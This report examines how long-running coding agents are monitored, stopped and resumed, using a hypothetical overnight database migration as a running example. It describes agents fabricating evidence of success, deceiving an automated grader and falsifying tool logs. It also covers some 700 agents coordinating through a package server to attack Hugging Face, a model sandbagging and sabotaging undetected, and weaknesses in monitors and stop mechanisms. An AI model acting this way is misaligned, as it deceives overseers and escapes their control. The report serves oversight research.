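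OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default for severe alarms. But even if everyone met these targets, a run could continue for an hour after detection, enough time for 125 more calls at the migration's pace.

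Limited coverage had been a bigger problem than speed. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of its leading models and their main training runs, but not every run with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, it also requires monitoring for all internal use with tools. OpenAI hasn't published error rates for this system either.

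Designers must also choose how much of a run a monitor reads at once, and how often. If a monitor reread the whole record after each of the migration's 1,000 calls, it would read about 500,000 call records in total, because each reading would include all the earlier calls. Rereading the record after every 50 calls would cut this to 10,500, but a harmful call might then go unread for 24 minutes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that warning signs before a failure can come in bursts and that agents may lose coherence abruptly instead of gradually, which is another reason for caution about long intervals. The survey found no validated general theory for deciding when to check.

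Reading only the most recent calls is cheaper still, but it can separate related actions. In the earlier database password example, the three steps were about 125 calls apart, so no window of 50 calls would contain more than one of them.

A summary can cover the whole run at a lower cost. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a system that summarizes a run as a graph of its distinct actions, linked in the order the agent took them, and as a sequence of problem-solving phases. Each time the agent chooses an action, a fixed algorithm updates the graph and checks it for drift before the action runs. The system queries a language model for advice only when the algorithm finds drift. It doesn't use a language model as the judge for the routine check because that judge would make its own mistakes and add unpredictability to an already unpredictable agent.

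The fixed algorithm is fast enough to run at every step, but it recognises only patterns that somebody has defined. An agent that repeats the same failed repair creates a loop in the graph, while one that posts its results on the wrong website probably creates no unusual pattern, because the website is wrong only in relation to what the user asked for.

### How early a monitor can detect a mistake

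A monitor that can pause a run has to judge it before the outcome is known. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) distinguishes an estimate based on the run so far from a judgment based on the full record. Research on coding agents suggests that the estimate is much harder to get right than the later judgment.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,794 runs of seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, then two people reviewed the whole run and decided the final labels.

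The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and the run was past recovery by about step 12, meaning the agent never corrected the error after that point. The first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project directory failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent built an entire website in the wrong directory, and nothing revealed the problem until step 23.

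Zhao and colleagues then tested whether another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could tell from only the beginning of a run whether the run was already past recovery. The test used 2,659 partial records from 600 runs, half of which eventually failed. When the model raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time. But given just the task's name, it detected only 18.2% of the records that were past recovery, and adding the task's main requirements raised this to only 28.8%. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while the agent could still recover.

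Giving the monitor the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. When something in the environment had blocked the agent, detection rose only from 38% to 42%, because the agent's behaviour already showed the problem. A monitor should therefore receive the user's original instructions in full.

The monitor raised false alarms on 2% to 3% of early records from successful runs, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each reading. If the migration's monitor read the run 20 times and each reading had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, it would raise at least one on about 40% of nights when nothing went wrong. Successive readings share most of their text, so their errors would overlap and the real figure would be lower.

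Pausing at every error would be worse, because agents in 71% of the successful runs made at least one error and recovered. Visible error signals don't separate good runs from bad ones either, since they appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents reacted to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. A monitor might do better to look for errors that the agent ignores, though this pattern comes from labels that people assigned in hindsight.

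Even a late alarm can be useful, because only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after they passed the point of recovery. Agents in 26% of the failed runs fabricated evidence of success, usually from about that point on, so a monitor should check the agent's own progress reports.

These detection rates may not carry over to current products. The agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer monitor might detect more. The runs were also far shorter than an overnight job, as is typical in this area of research. For example, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,518 runs that it classes as long, but those on its two coding benchmarks averaged only 28 and 33 steps.

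Wang and colleagues, who cite the Terminal-Bench study, found a similar pattern in 95 failed multi-agent runs. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, but in 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. Most often an agent received it and never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

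An agent or tool flagged some deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the system made a new plan that kept the mistaken belief, and the same problem returned in another form. An alarm is therefore more useful if it identifies the mistaken belief and the evidence against it.

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence would have noticed 74% of the failures. They made that judgement with the whole record and the knowledge that the run had failed. Zhao and colleagues measured a much lower rate, 28.8%, for a monitor that had neither, so their figure is the better guide to live monitoring. The two studies also looked at different systems, which may account for some of the gap.

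The 95-run study also has weaker labels. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers had no human annotations made under the same protocol for comparison. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label. Those 88 runs came from question-answering systems, so the study provides little direct evidence about coding agents.

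### Reasoning text as a signal

An agent's reasoning text can reveal a purpose that its actions leave unclear. An agent that lists the folders on a shared server may be looking for a software package or for another user's files, and a monitor may be able to tell which by reading its reasoning. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes the agents as highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated grader.

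Anthropic's auto-mode classifier never receives the agent's prose, because the agent might use it to justify a bad action. OpenAI's monitors do read the agent's reasoning, which might reveal such an action. A designer could combine the two approaches by counting the agent's words as evidence that an action is bad, but never as evidence that it is acceptable.

The signal works only while models write down what they are doing, and it has become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information and has more control over what its reasoning contains. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The rise, which Forkast presents as an improvement, is a risk for monitoring because a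 model that can shape its reasoning on request can also leave things out.

OpenAI says its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

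The decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard tests of how much a model's reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour, according to passages of Astra's system card reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes the card as finding that monitorability was significantly lower across most lengths of output.

Astra may still be the safer model to leave running overnight. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better behaviour, and the results of its other alignment tests support this. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on reasoning text, a model that reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The overview doesn't separate the two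 explanations.

Future model designs could weaken the signal further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped architecture, in which a model passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety researchers told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until reasoning became unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

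OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, and acknowledges that it needs methods that don't depend on reasoning text. Activation classifiers are one candidate. Monitoring can also use the agent's actions, which remain visible even when it writes little. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the information lost from the reasoning text these methods replace.

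### Coordination between agents

A harmful sequence can also span several sessions. Suppose the developer divides the migration among four agents that share one repository. One agent finds the database password and records it in a shared notes file. A second agent reads the file and uses the password to change the live database. The first agent's transcript shows it taking notes, and the second's shows it using a credential from the project's own files.

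A far larger case led to the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared server for software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

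The agents divided the work among themselves. One found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the others. Another sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that could be traced to that agent. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments because the results would help the group. A monitor reading only one of those sessions might find a strange experiment and a failed task but miss the reason for both, which would be in another agent's transcript.

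Monitoring each session separately would still have caught much of the attack. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But hundreds of separate flags don't show that the runs belong to one operation, and responders can underestimate the danger if they handle each flag in isolation.

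OpenAI's staff had early warnings and underestimated them. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led OpenAI to take the server offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents started a new board the next day.

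OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a reason to escalate. It also says its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has confirmed this claim, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had made the recorded tool activity differ from what actually ran, though only in small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile, because METR found the altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

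Reading across sessions in depth is expensive. METR's three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, used about $400,000 of computing credits and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their automated search missed altered tool calls in the run of the agent that had started the message board.

Monitoring can begin with the resources that sessions share, which takes less compute than having a model read four transcripts. In the migration, the harness could record which agents write to the notes file and raise an alert when an agent uses a password that the developer never gave it.

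## Stopping a run so that nothing further happens

An alert about a misused password is useful only if somebody can stop the agents that are using it. Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses, offer approval requests, cancellation and timeouts for this purpose, but these features often stop less than developers would expect from their names.

### What a stop should guarantee

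*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) sets out what an operator can reasonably expect. While a decision is pending, no action in the run that needs approval takes effect, and a rejected action never does. Once the harness has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing further from the run takes effect. Resuming a paused run also shouldn't repeat an action, though that is a separate problem from stopping.

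An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back by itself. For an email, this is when the tool hands it over for delivery, not when the tool writes it. The guarantees don't cover effects that the harness released before the stop, and they don't limit how long a decision may take.

Frameworks imply these guarantees without formally making them. Khan points out that the documentation for LangGraph, a widely used framework, describes pausing the whole workflow and gives sending an email as an example of an action to hold until the workflow resumes. An operator who reads this would probably expect the pause to stop everything.

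### How an action escapes a pause

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, and many harnesses run them in parallel. If one call needs approval, the harness may hold only that call and let the others finish.

Suppose that at 04:40 the migration agent requests two calls together. One changes the structure of the live database, and the other pushes code written for the new structure. The developer has required approval only for the database change because they expect the whole run to wait while approval is pending.

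| Time | Database change | Branch push |
|---|---|---|
| 04:40:00 | The model requests it | The model requests it in the same reply |
| 04:40:01 | The harness holds it and asks for approval | The harness starts it |
| 04:40:04 | Still waiting | The code reaches the shared repository and starts an automatic build |
| 06:00:00 | The developer rejects it | The code has been in the repository for 80 minutes |

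The rejection protects the database, but the team's repository now contains code that doesn't work with it. A faster decision would not have helped, because in Khan's tests the parallel action always finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small fixed programs and no language model, so the results don't depend on a model's behavior. Each program recorded whether an action took effect during a pause. Five of the frameworks can pause to ask for approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, a parallel action took effect while the approval request was open. The sixth, CrewAI, has no such pause because it asks for human review only after a tool has run.

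In a further test, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the request ran despite the pause. The pause held back all 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch and all 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. LangGraph therefore holds actions that depend on the approval and starts no new steps, but it doesn't stop actions already running alongside the request.

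#### How often models trigger the problem

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each 100 times on each of three tasks. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none.

The 215 runs don't show how often this happens in normal use, because Khan chose the three tasks that triggered the problem. Across all ten tasks in a broader trial, 14% of GPT-4o's runs and 4% of Claude's included the kind of parallel request that can lead to an escape, compared with 44% and 9% on the chosen three.

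The design of the test workflow also matters. The models had requested a risky action together with harmless lookups, and the workflow put the approval request and the risky action on separate branches. Coding agents usually attach the approval to the risky action itself, in which case only the lookups should run during the pause. The danger is therefore greatest for actions without their own approval requirement, like the push in the migration.

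On ordinary tasks, models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 replies with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, an independent benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. In 71 of these replies, the models requested an action that would need approval, and none of the 71 also contained a lookup. Claude never requested two changes in one reply, but GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 replies that included a change. This result deserves as much weight as the 215 escapes, because Khan didn't write these tasks.

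But how often a model requests several actions in one reply depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two separate actions, such as merging a branch and announcing it, the model requested both in one reply in all 500 runs. Coding agents often get jobs like these. An attacker can also cause a model to combine requests. After reading a support ticket with a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and Claude did so in 7.

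*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by a single author, Khan, who also built the repair it recommends. It doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, and most of the models it tests are older than those in current coding agents. Khan collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none describes a parallel action taking effect while somebody was deciding. The framework tests are good evidence that the weakness exists, but there is little evidence that it has caused much harm so far.

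The simplest fix is for the harness to run calls one at a time whenever any of them needs approval. τ-bench's own agent discards every call after the first in each reply. Khan objects that running actions in sequence is slower than running them in parallel. That matters little for the migration, because only 13 of the 1,000 calls change anything outside the workspace, and the agent could still read files and run tests in parallel.

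### Tools that keep working after a stop

A harness can stop waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. For example, it may run a slow command in a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program. When the user cancels, the harness stops waiting and reports that the run has ended. The thread never receives the cancellation, so it finishes the command.

Khan reproduced this in all five Python frameworks, but tools written in a style that Python can interrupt stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, tools written in the equivalent style kept going, because JavaScript can't interrupt that kind of operation. So whether a cancellation works can depend on how the tool is written, which the person who cancels the run has no way to know.

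The frameworks varied more in how they handled timeouts. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft Agent Framework, an action could take effect after the program had reported a timeout. LlamaIndex passed the test. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action still took effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let developers attach its timeout to a tool it can't interrupt. This seems the best of these designs, because developers discover the problem while building the agent.

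Joshi found both failures in the harness that the earlier checklist came from. In three runs, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. The harness then exited with the code that normally means success, so a script supervising an overnight run could have recorded the interrupted job as complete. In another run, the harness reported a timeout after three seconds, but the command kept running and held up the run for 45 seconds.

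When Joshi killed the whole harness abruptly, the command also stopped in all three attempts. The orderly stop was therefore less effective than the forced one. These results come from a few runs of one private program with scripted model replies, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

Falsely reporting that an operation has stopped can be worse than not stopping it. Suppose the migration's database change has a one-minute timeout but needs three minutes. At 04:41 the harness reports to the model that the change timed out. The agent proceeds as if nothing had happened and tries a different version at 04:42, while the first is still running. Depending on the database, the second change may wait, fail or leave the tables in an unplanned state.

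### A gate outside the harness

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that every outside effect must pass through. Just before a tool acts, a wrapper around it sends the gate an identifier for the run, an identifier for the action and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then releases, holds or refuses the action, and the tool acts only if the gate releases it.

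The gate keeps its own record of decisions. If a person rejects an action, the gate blocks any later attempt at the same action. If a person cancels the run, the gate blocks everything the run submits afterwards. An abandoned worker thread can keep computing, but the gate blocks any action the thread then submits. In the 1,200 live runs, no action that had to go through the gate escaped.

During a pause, SoundGate holds only the actions that the developer has marked as needing approval and lets the rest of the run proceed. In the migration, it would hold the push at 04:40 only if the developer had marked pushes as well as database changes. SoundGate enforces the developer's list reliably, but it can't add actions that the developer left out.

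The gate adds little delay. Khan ran 20 τ-bench episodes in which the gate approved every change immediately. Changes took a median of 1.1 milliseconds longer, and at most 3.3, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. The gate refused none of the 20 legitimate changes, but that sample is too small to rule out occasional errors. For the migration's 13 outside actions, the gate would add about 14 milliseconds over the whole night. A version that saves each decision to disk before replying took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds per action. These figures exclude the time a person takes to decide, which would be far longer.

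The fix works only if every effect goes through a wrapped tool. If a developer forgets to wrap one, it runs without a permission check and nobody notices. Full coverage is hard to ensure for coding agents because they usually have a shell, and a script run from the shell can push code, call a web service or connect to a database.

Khan therefore recommends having the operating system block the agent's processes from every network destination except the gate. A tool that someone forgot to route through the gate then fails with a visible error. Shared files and other channels on the same machine need separate restrictions. Khan demonstrated these blocks only on Linux.

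A complete network block would also stop a coding agent from downloading the packages that its builds need, so the developer has to allow some exceptions, and each one is a possible way around the gate. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had exchanged messages through a package server. The gate can also fail. Khan has the tools refuse to act when they can't reach it, so an outage halts all outside work until somebody restores the gate.

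### Where to apply a stop

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) argues that many parties share control of an AI agent, so stopping it at one point may leave activity running elsewhere. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where somebody could halt it. For a coding agent, those places include its processes, the model service, its credentials, the network and any channels it shares with other agents.

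#### Processes and helper agents

One command can start many processes. A test command in the migration might start a shell, which starts a test runner, which starts a temporary web server. Killing only the shell can leave the other two running. Operating systems let a harness put related processes in a process group and signal them all at once, and Joshi recommends killing the whole group.

The harness also has to prevent new work from starting. Joshi advises checking for a stop before every tool call and every model request, because a call can still start after the stop if the harness checks only once per step. The harness should also withdraw open approval requests so that nobody can click "allow" on an old one and start an action in a stopped run.

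In 15 of 88 runs of Joshi's harness, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness had exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they kept running. Other work may run outside the process group, such as a job on a computing cluster or a statement that a database server is already executing. To stop that work, the harness needs a record of what it started and a way to cancel each job or statement on the system running it.

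Subagents need to be stopped too. Under Joshi's rule, stopping the main agent also stops its subagents, and each subagent's result records who stopped it. Commands that a subagent started can still keep running after it stops. One of the public reports Khan found describes a cancellation that never reached the innermost active agent.

#### The model service

An agent can't choose new actions without replies from the model. *Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, explains which requests for those replies the company's service can block. If an application uses the newer Responses API with stored reasoning, a continuous connection or OpenAI's own compaction, the service can recognise later requests in the same conversation and block them. Without any of these features, OpenAI can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically, even if the developer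 has set up a webhook (an address that receives alerts). The system doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API.

A block at the model service does not stop commands that are already running. The harness might also continue the run with another company's model. Joshi describes harnesses that switch to a backup model when the first is unavailable, and one of these could treat a safety block as an outage.

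A stop at this level can also affect far more people than intended. Perez writes that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

#### Credentials, networks and shared channels

Revoking a credential can stop an agent even when nobody can find its processes. If the developer revokes the migration's repository key, no copy of the agent can push with it. But an open connection may stay open, and the agent may have found other credentials. Cutting off the network prevents the agent from using any credential remotely, though a process can still change local files.

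The owner of a system under attack can also block an agent without having access to the agent itself. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion before anyone knew who was responsible. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Such a block protects only the owner's system, so the agents can still try other systems.

Closing a channel between agents has the same limitation. Taking the package server offline didn't keep OpenAI's agents from starting a new message board. Ending their communication also required stopping the agents, or at least closing every other channel between them.

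#### Stopping in a safe order

Killing everything at once can do damage. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such laws rarely explain what that means. Perez compares the problem to shutting down an industrial plant, where operators have to follow a sequence.

For the migration, a sensible order would be to refuse new calls and then deal with the database change. Some databases automatically undo an interrupted change, but others may leave it half finished, so the harness should either cancel the change through the database or let it complete. After that, the harness can safely kill the remaining processes and revoke the credentials.

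### What to tell the model afterwards

If the run may continue, the model needs an accurate account of what happened to each call. Joshi recommends different messages for a call that never ran, one that started but didn't finish and one that another agent stopped. If a stop closes an approval request, the harness should report that nobody refused the request. Joshi warns against reporting it as "denied, do not retry", which could make the model abandon an action that the user would have approved.

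When the harness cannot determine whether an action took effect, it should report this and instruct the model to check before trying again. In the database example, the message at 04:41 should have reported that the wait had ended but the change might still be running. The model could then have checked the state of the tables instead of sending another change.

### Who decides on an alert

Stopping a run also requires somebody with the authority to stop it and a rule for when nobody answers. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents on AI and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when a system may resume. For now, companies and individual developers mostly have to set these rules themselves.

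Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff must now pause any of the company's own training runs or evaluations if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert about the agents' first message board. Even under the new rule, staff can wrongly decide that an alert is false.

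OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model pauses the session and then prompts the user. Whether to pause before investigating depends on how much damage the agent could do in the meantime. At the migration's pace, an agent left running during a 30-minute investigation would make about 62 calls. Pausing it instead would mean about two fewer accepted handlers if the alarm proved false. That loss is worth accepting if the alert concerns the live database, but not if it concerns only a possibly inefficient plan.

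Both arrangements depend on somebody being available. If the monitor pauses the migration at one in the morning and the developer wakes at six, a false alarm means about 20 fewer accepted handlers. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight should decide in advance which alarms justify a phone call.

The harness can apply a default decision to a single held action without stopping the rest of the run. Khan demonstrated a timer that rejects a held action when its deadline passes, after which even a late approval can't release it. Joshi disagrees, arguing that an approval request should never be decided automatically, and four of the five harnesses that Joshi compared on this point wait indefinitely. The timer seems better for an unattended run, provided the harness tells the model that the deadline passed and nobody rejected the action. The agent can then leave the push or database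 change for the morning and continue with other work. A timer can't replace a pause when the alert concerns the purpose of the whole run, because the agent's next actions may serve the same purpose.

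## Resuming a paused run without repeating work

The developer may not approve the migration agent's database change until six in the morning, long after the harness process has shut down. The harness then has to resume the run from whatever it saved.

### What must survive a pause

Besides the transcript, the harness has to save the run's position in the task (at 04:40, 33 of 40 handlers converted), the exact call awaiting approval and the user's constraints. It also has to record effects outside the workspace, such as which branches the agent has pushed, because an older copy of the workspace doesn't show a later push.

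The agent's own account can't replace that record. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to consider another supplier. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent might request approval again or order a second laptop. The harness therefore needs a record that the agent can't edit.

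The record should also separate attempts from results. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent that operates desktop software, makes this distinction in its summaries. For example, an export command shows only that the agent tried to save a file. Seeing the saved file confirms that the export worked.

### A crash between an effect and its log entry

Suppose the migration's database change converts prices from pounds to pence by multiplying each one by 100. The harness logs the start of the change and sends it to the database. The database completes the change, but the harness crashes before logging the result.

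After a restart, the log shows that the change started but records no result, whether the harness crashed before or after the change reached the database. If the change did reach the database, running it again turns a £20 price into £2,000. If it didn't, skipping it means the new code reads £20 as 20 pence.

When a harness can't tell whether an action happened, it can skip the action, which may then never happen (at-most-once execution), or repeat it until it receives confirmation, in which case the action may happen twice (at-least-once execution). Developers usually want exactly-once execution, but the harness generally can't guarantee this alone because the action's effect and the log are on different systems. A database change can be an exception if the database also stores the log entry and commits both in a single transaction.

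Some actions, such as pushing a commit to a branch, are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. For other actions, a service can accept an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result without repeating the action.

### How models handle uncertain outcomes

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services such as billing, email and deployment. Li made selected requests fail in ambiguous ways and compared the agents' behaviour with a ledger of what had really happened.

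When a service had completed a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. When the first request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then both requests took effect.

More careful checking can't solve this in general. Suppose one request is lost and another will take effect in an hour. Until then, every check returns the same result for both, so an agent that retries the lost request within the hour will also retry the delayed one. Waiting works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes.

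Idempotency keys worked much better: when every service that needed them accepted them, the duplicate rate across all tested faults fell from 28% to 4%. After delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The agent changed the key in two retries, for example by adding "-retry1", and both caused duplicates. The remaining duplicates followed first attempts that had no key.

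Harnesses should also avoid automatically retrying such requests without a key. Automatic retries reduced the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

These rates apply only after a failure that Li introduced, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary work. Most instructions also included a request that each action happen exactly once, and duplicates were more common without it. The agents' final reports were a poor safeguard, since they reported success in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate.

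### When the model writes the request again

Li's agents could reuse a key because they still had their conversation. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before the request has no record of the key, so it has to write the request again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob under a new reference number. A service that Bob controls then crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restore made a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten runs without one did.

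Conventional recovery methods rely on a program repeating the same request, but a language model may produce a different identifier, wording or order of actions. Even with random sampling turned off, small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

After a crash, the harness can avoid repeating work by resending a saved copy of the original request with its key, instead of asking the model to write the request again. This doesn't help when someone deliberately returns to an earlier point so that the agent can make a different choice.

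### Six properties of a reliable resume

Khan's *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out six properties that an agent framework should have when it saves and resumes a run.

| Property | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last saved state, or from an identical state rebuilt from the log. |
| Effect exactly-once | Pauses and crashes never cause an outside effect to happen twice on the same branch. |
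| Fork determinism | If someone reopens a decision and gives a different answer, the new branch follows the new answer. |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects malformed state with an error and doesn't save it. |
| Consume-once | An answer to an approval request can continue the run only once, and delivering it again has no effect. |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from the same saved record make the same choices about what to skip and what to run. |

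Khan also requires that runs can eventually finish, because a framework that refused every resume could have all six properties. Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict, because a second copy of an answer might be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a new branch. The framework can't distinguish the two unless the message contains a marker for new branches.

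#### Tests of five frameworks

Khan tested July 2026 releases of five frameworks, mostly using fixed programs like those in *Stop Means Stop*. A separate counter recorded each effect.

| Framework and version | Result after a crash or restore |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed work ran again after a crash, but not after an ordinary approval pause. |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Completed work ran again. |
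| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | One approval method repeated nothing, while another repeated earlier code, as its documentation warns. |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | The run couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step. |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Restoring the same state twice repeated nothing, in a narrower test. |

LangGraph repeated a completed step even after saving its result, although its documentation says successful steps won't run again. In one test, Khan killed a two-step program after each of its five save operations. Completed work ran again in all four cases where the program had not yet finished.

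CrewAI makes a similar promise about checkpoints in its documentation. In Khan's test, CrewAI rebuilt its state from the beginning, so the final state looked correct. Only the separate counter showed that the first step's effect had happened twice. A harness therefore can't rule out duplicate effects by inspecting its own state.

LangGraph also failed when a person reopened a decision. If the person first approved and then rejected, LangGraph ignored the rejection and followed the approval again. This happened in all 80 runs with live Claude models.

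#### One approval used several times

Khan found that an approved action can run more than once in LangGraph. When two copies of a harness shared the same stored run and both received the developer's approval, the action ran twice in all ten trials on the main test machine. When 16 processes delivered the same approval at once, it ran 16 times in each of ten trials. Delivering the approval again after the run had finished had no effect.

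The problem arises because each process reads the request as pending, and LangGraph doesn't reliably record the approval as used until the approved step finishes, so the approval stays reusable for about as long as the step takes. Khan tested steps of up to five seconds. If the pattern holds for longer steps, the approval for a three-minute database change would stay reusable for about three minutes.

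The remedy is to claim the approval in shared storage before the step starts, using an operation that only one process can complete. Khan's add-on, REMIT, does this for LangGraph, and in the tests it let one process continue and blocked the other. An earlier version claimed the approval when LangGraph saved the answer, by which time the action had already happened. The protection is off by default because inspecting a paused run can also claim its approval unless the caller marks the request as an inspection.

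Like *Stop Means Stop*, *Resume Means Resume* is a single-author preprint that recommends the author's own repair and doesn't test Claude Code or Codex. The test code was still private when the preprint appeared. Khan doesn't claim that the six properties are complete, that the five frameworks represent the field or that the tests show how common these failures are. The mathematical proofs cover the specification and parts of REMIT, not the frameworks. Later releases of the frameworks may behave differently.

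One alternative is an engine designed for durable execution, which records each step's result so that recovery can reuse it. DBOS, the engine Khan tested, passed every check but took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval. Even with such an engine, actions on outside services may need idempotency keys.

### Replay or fork

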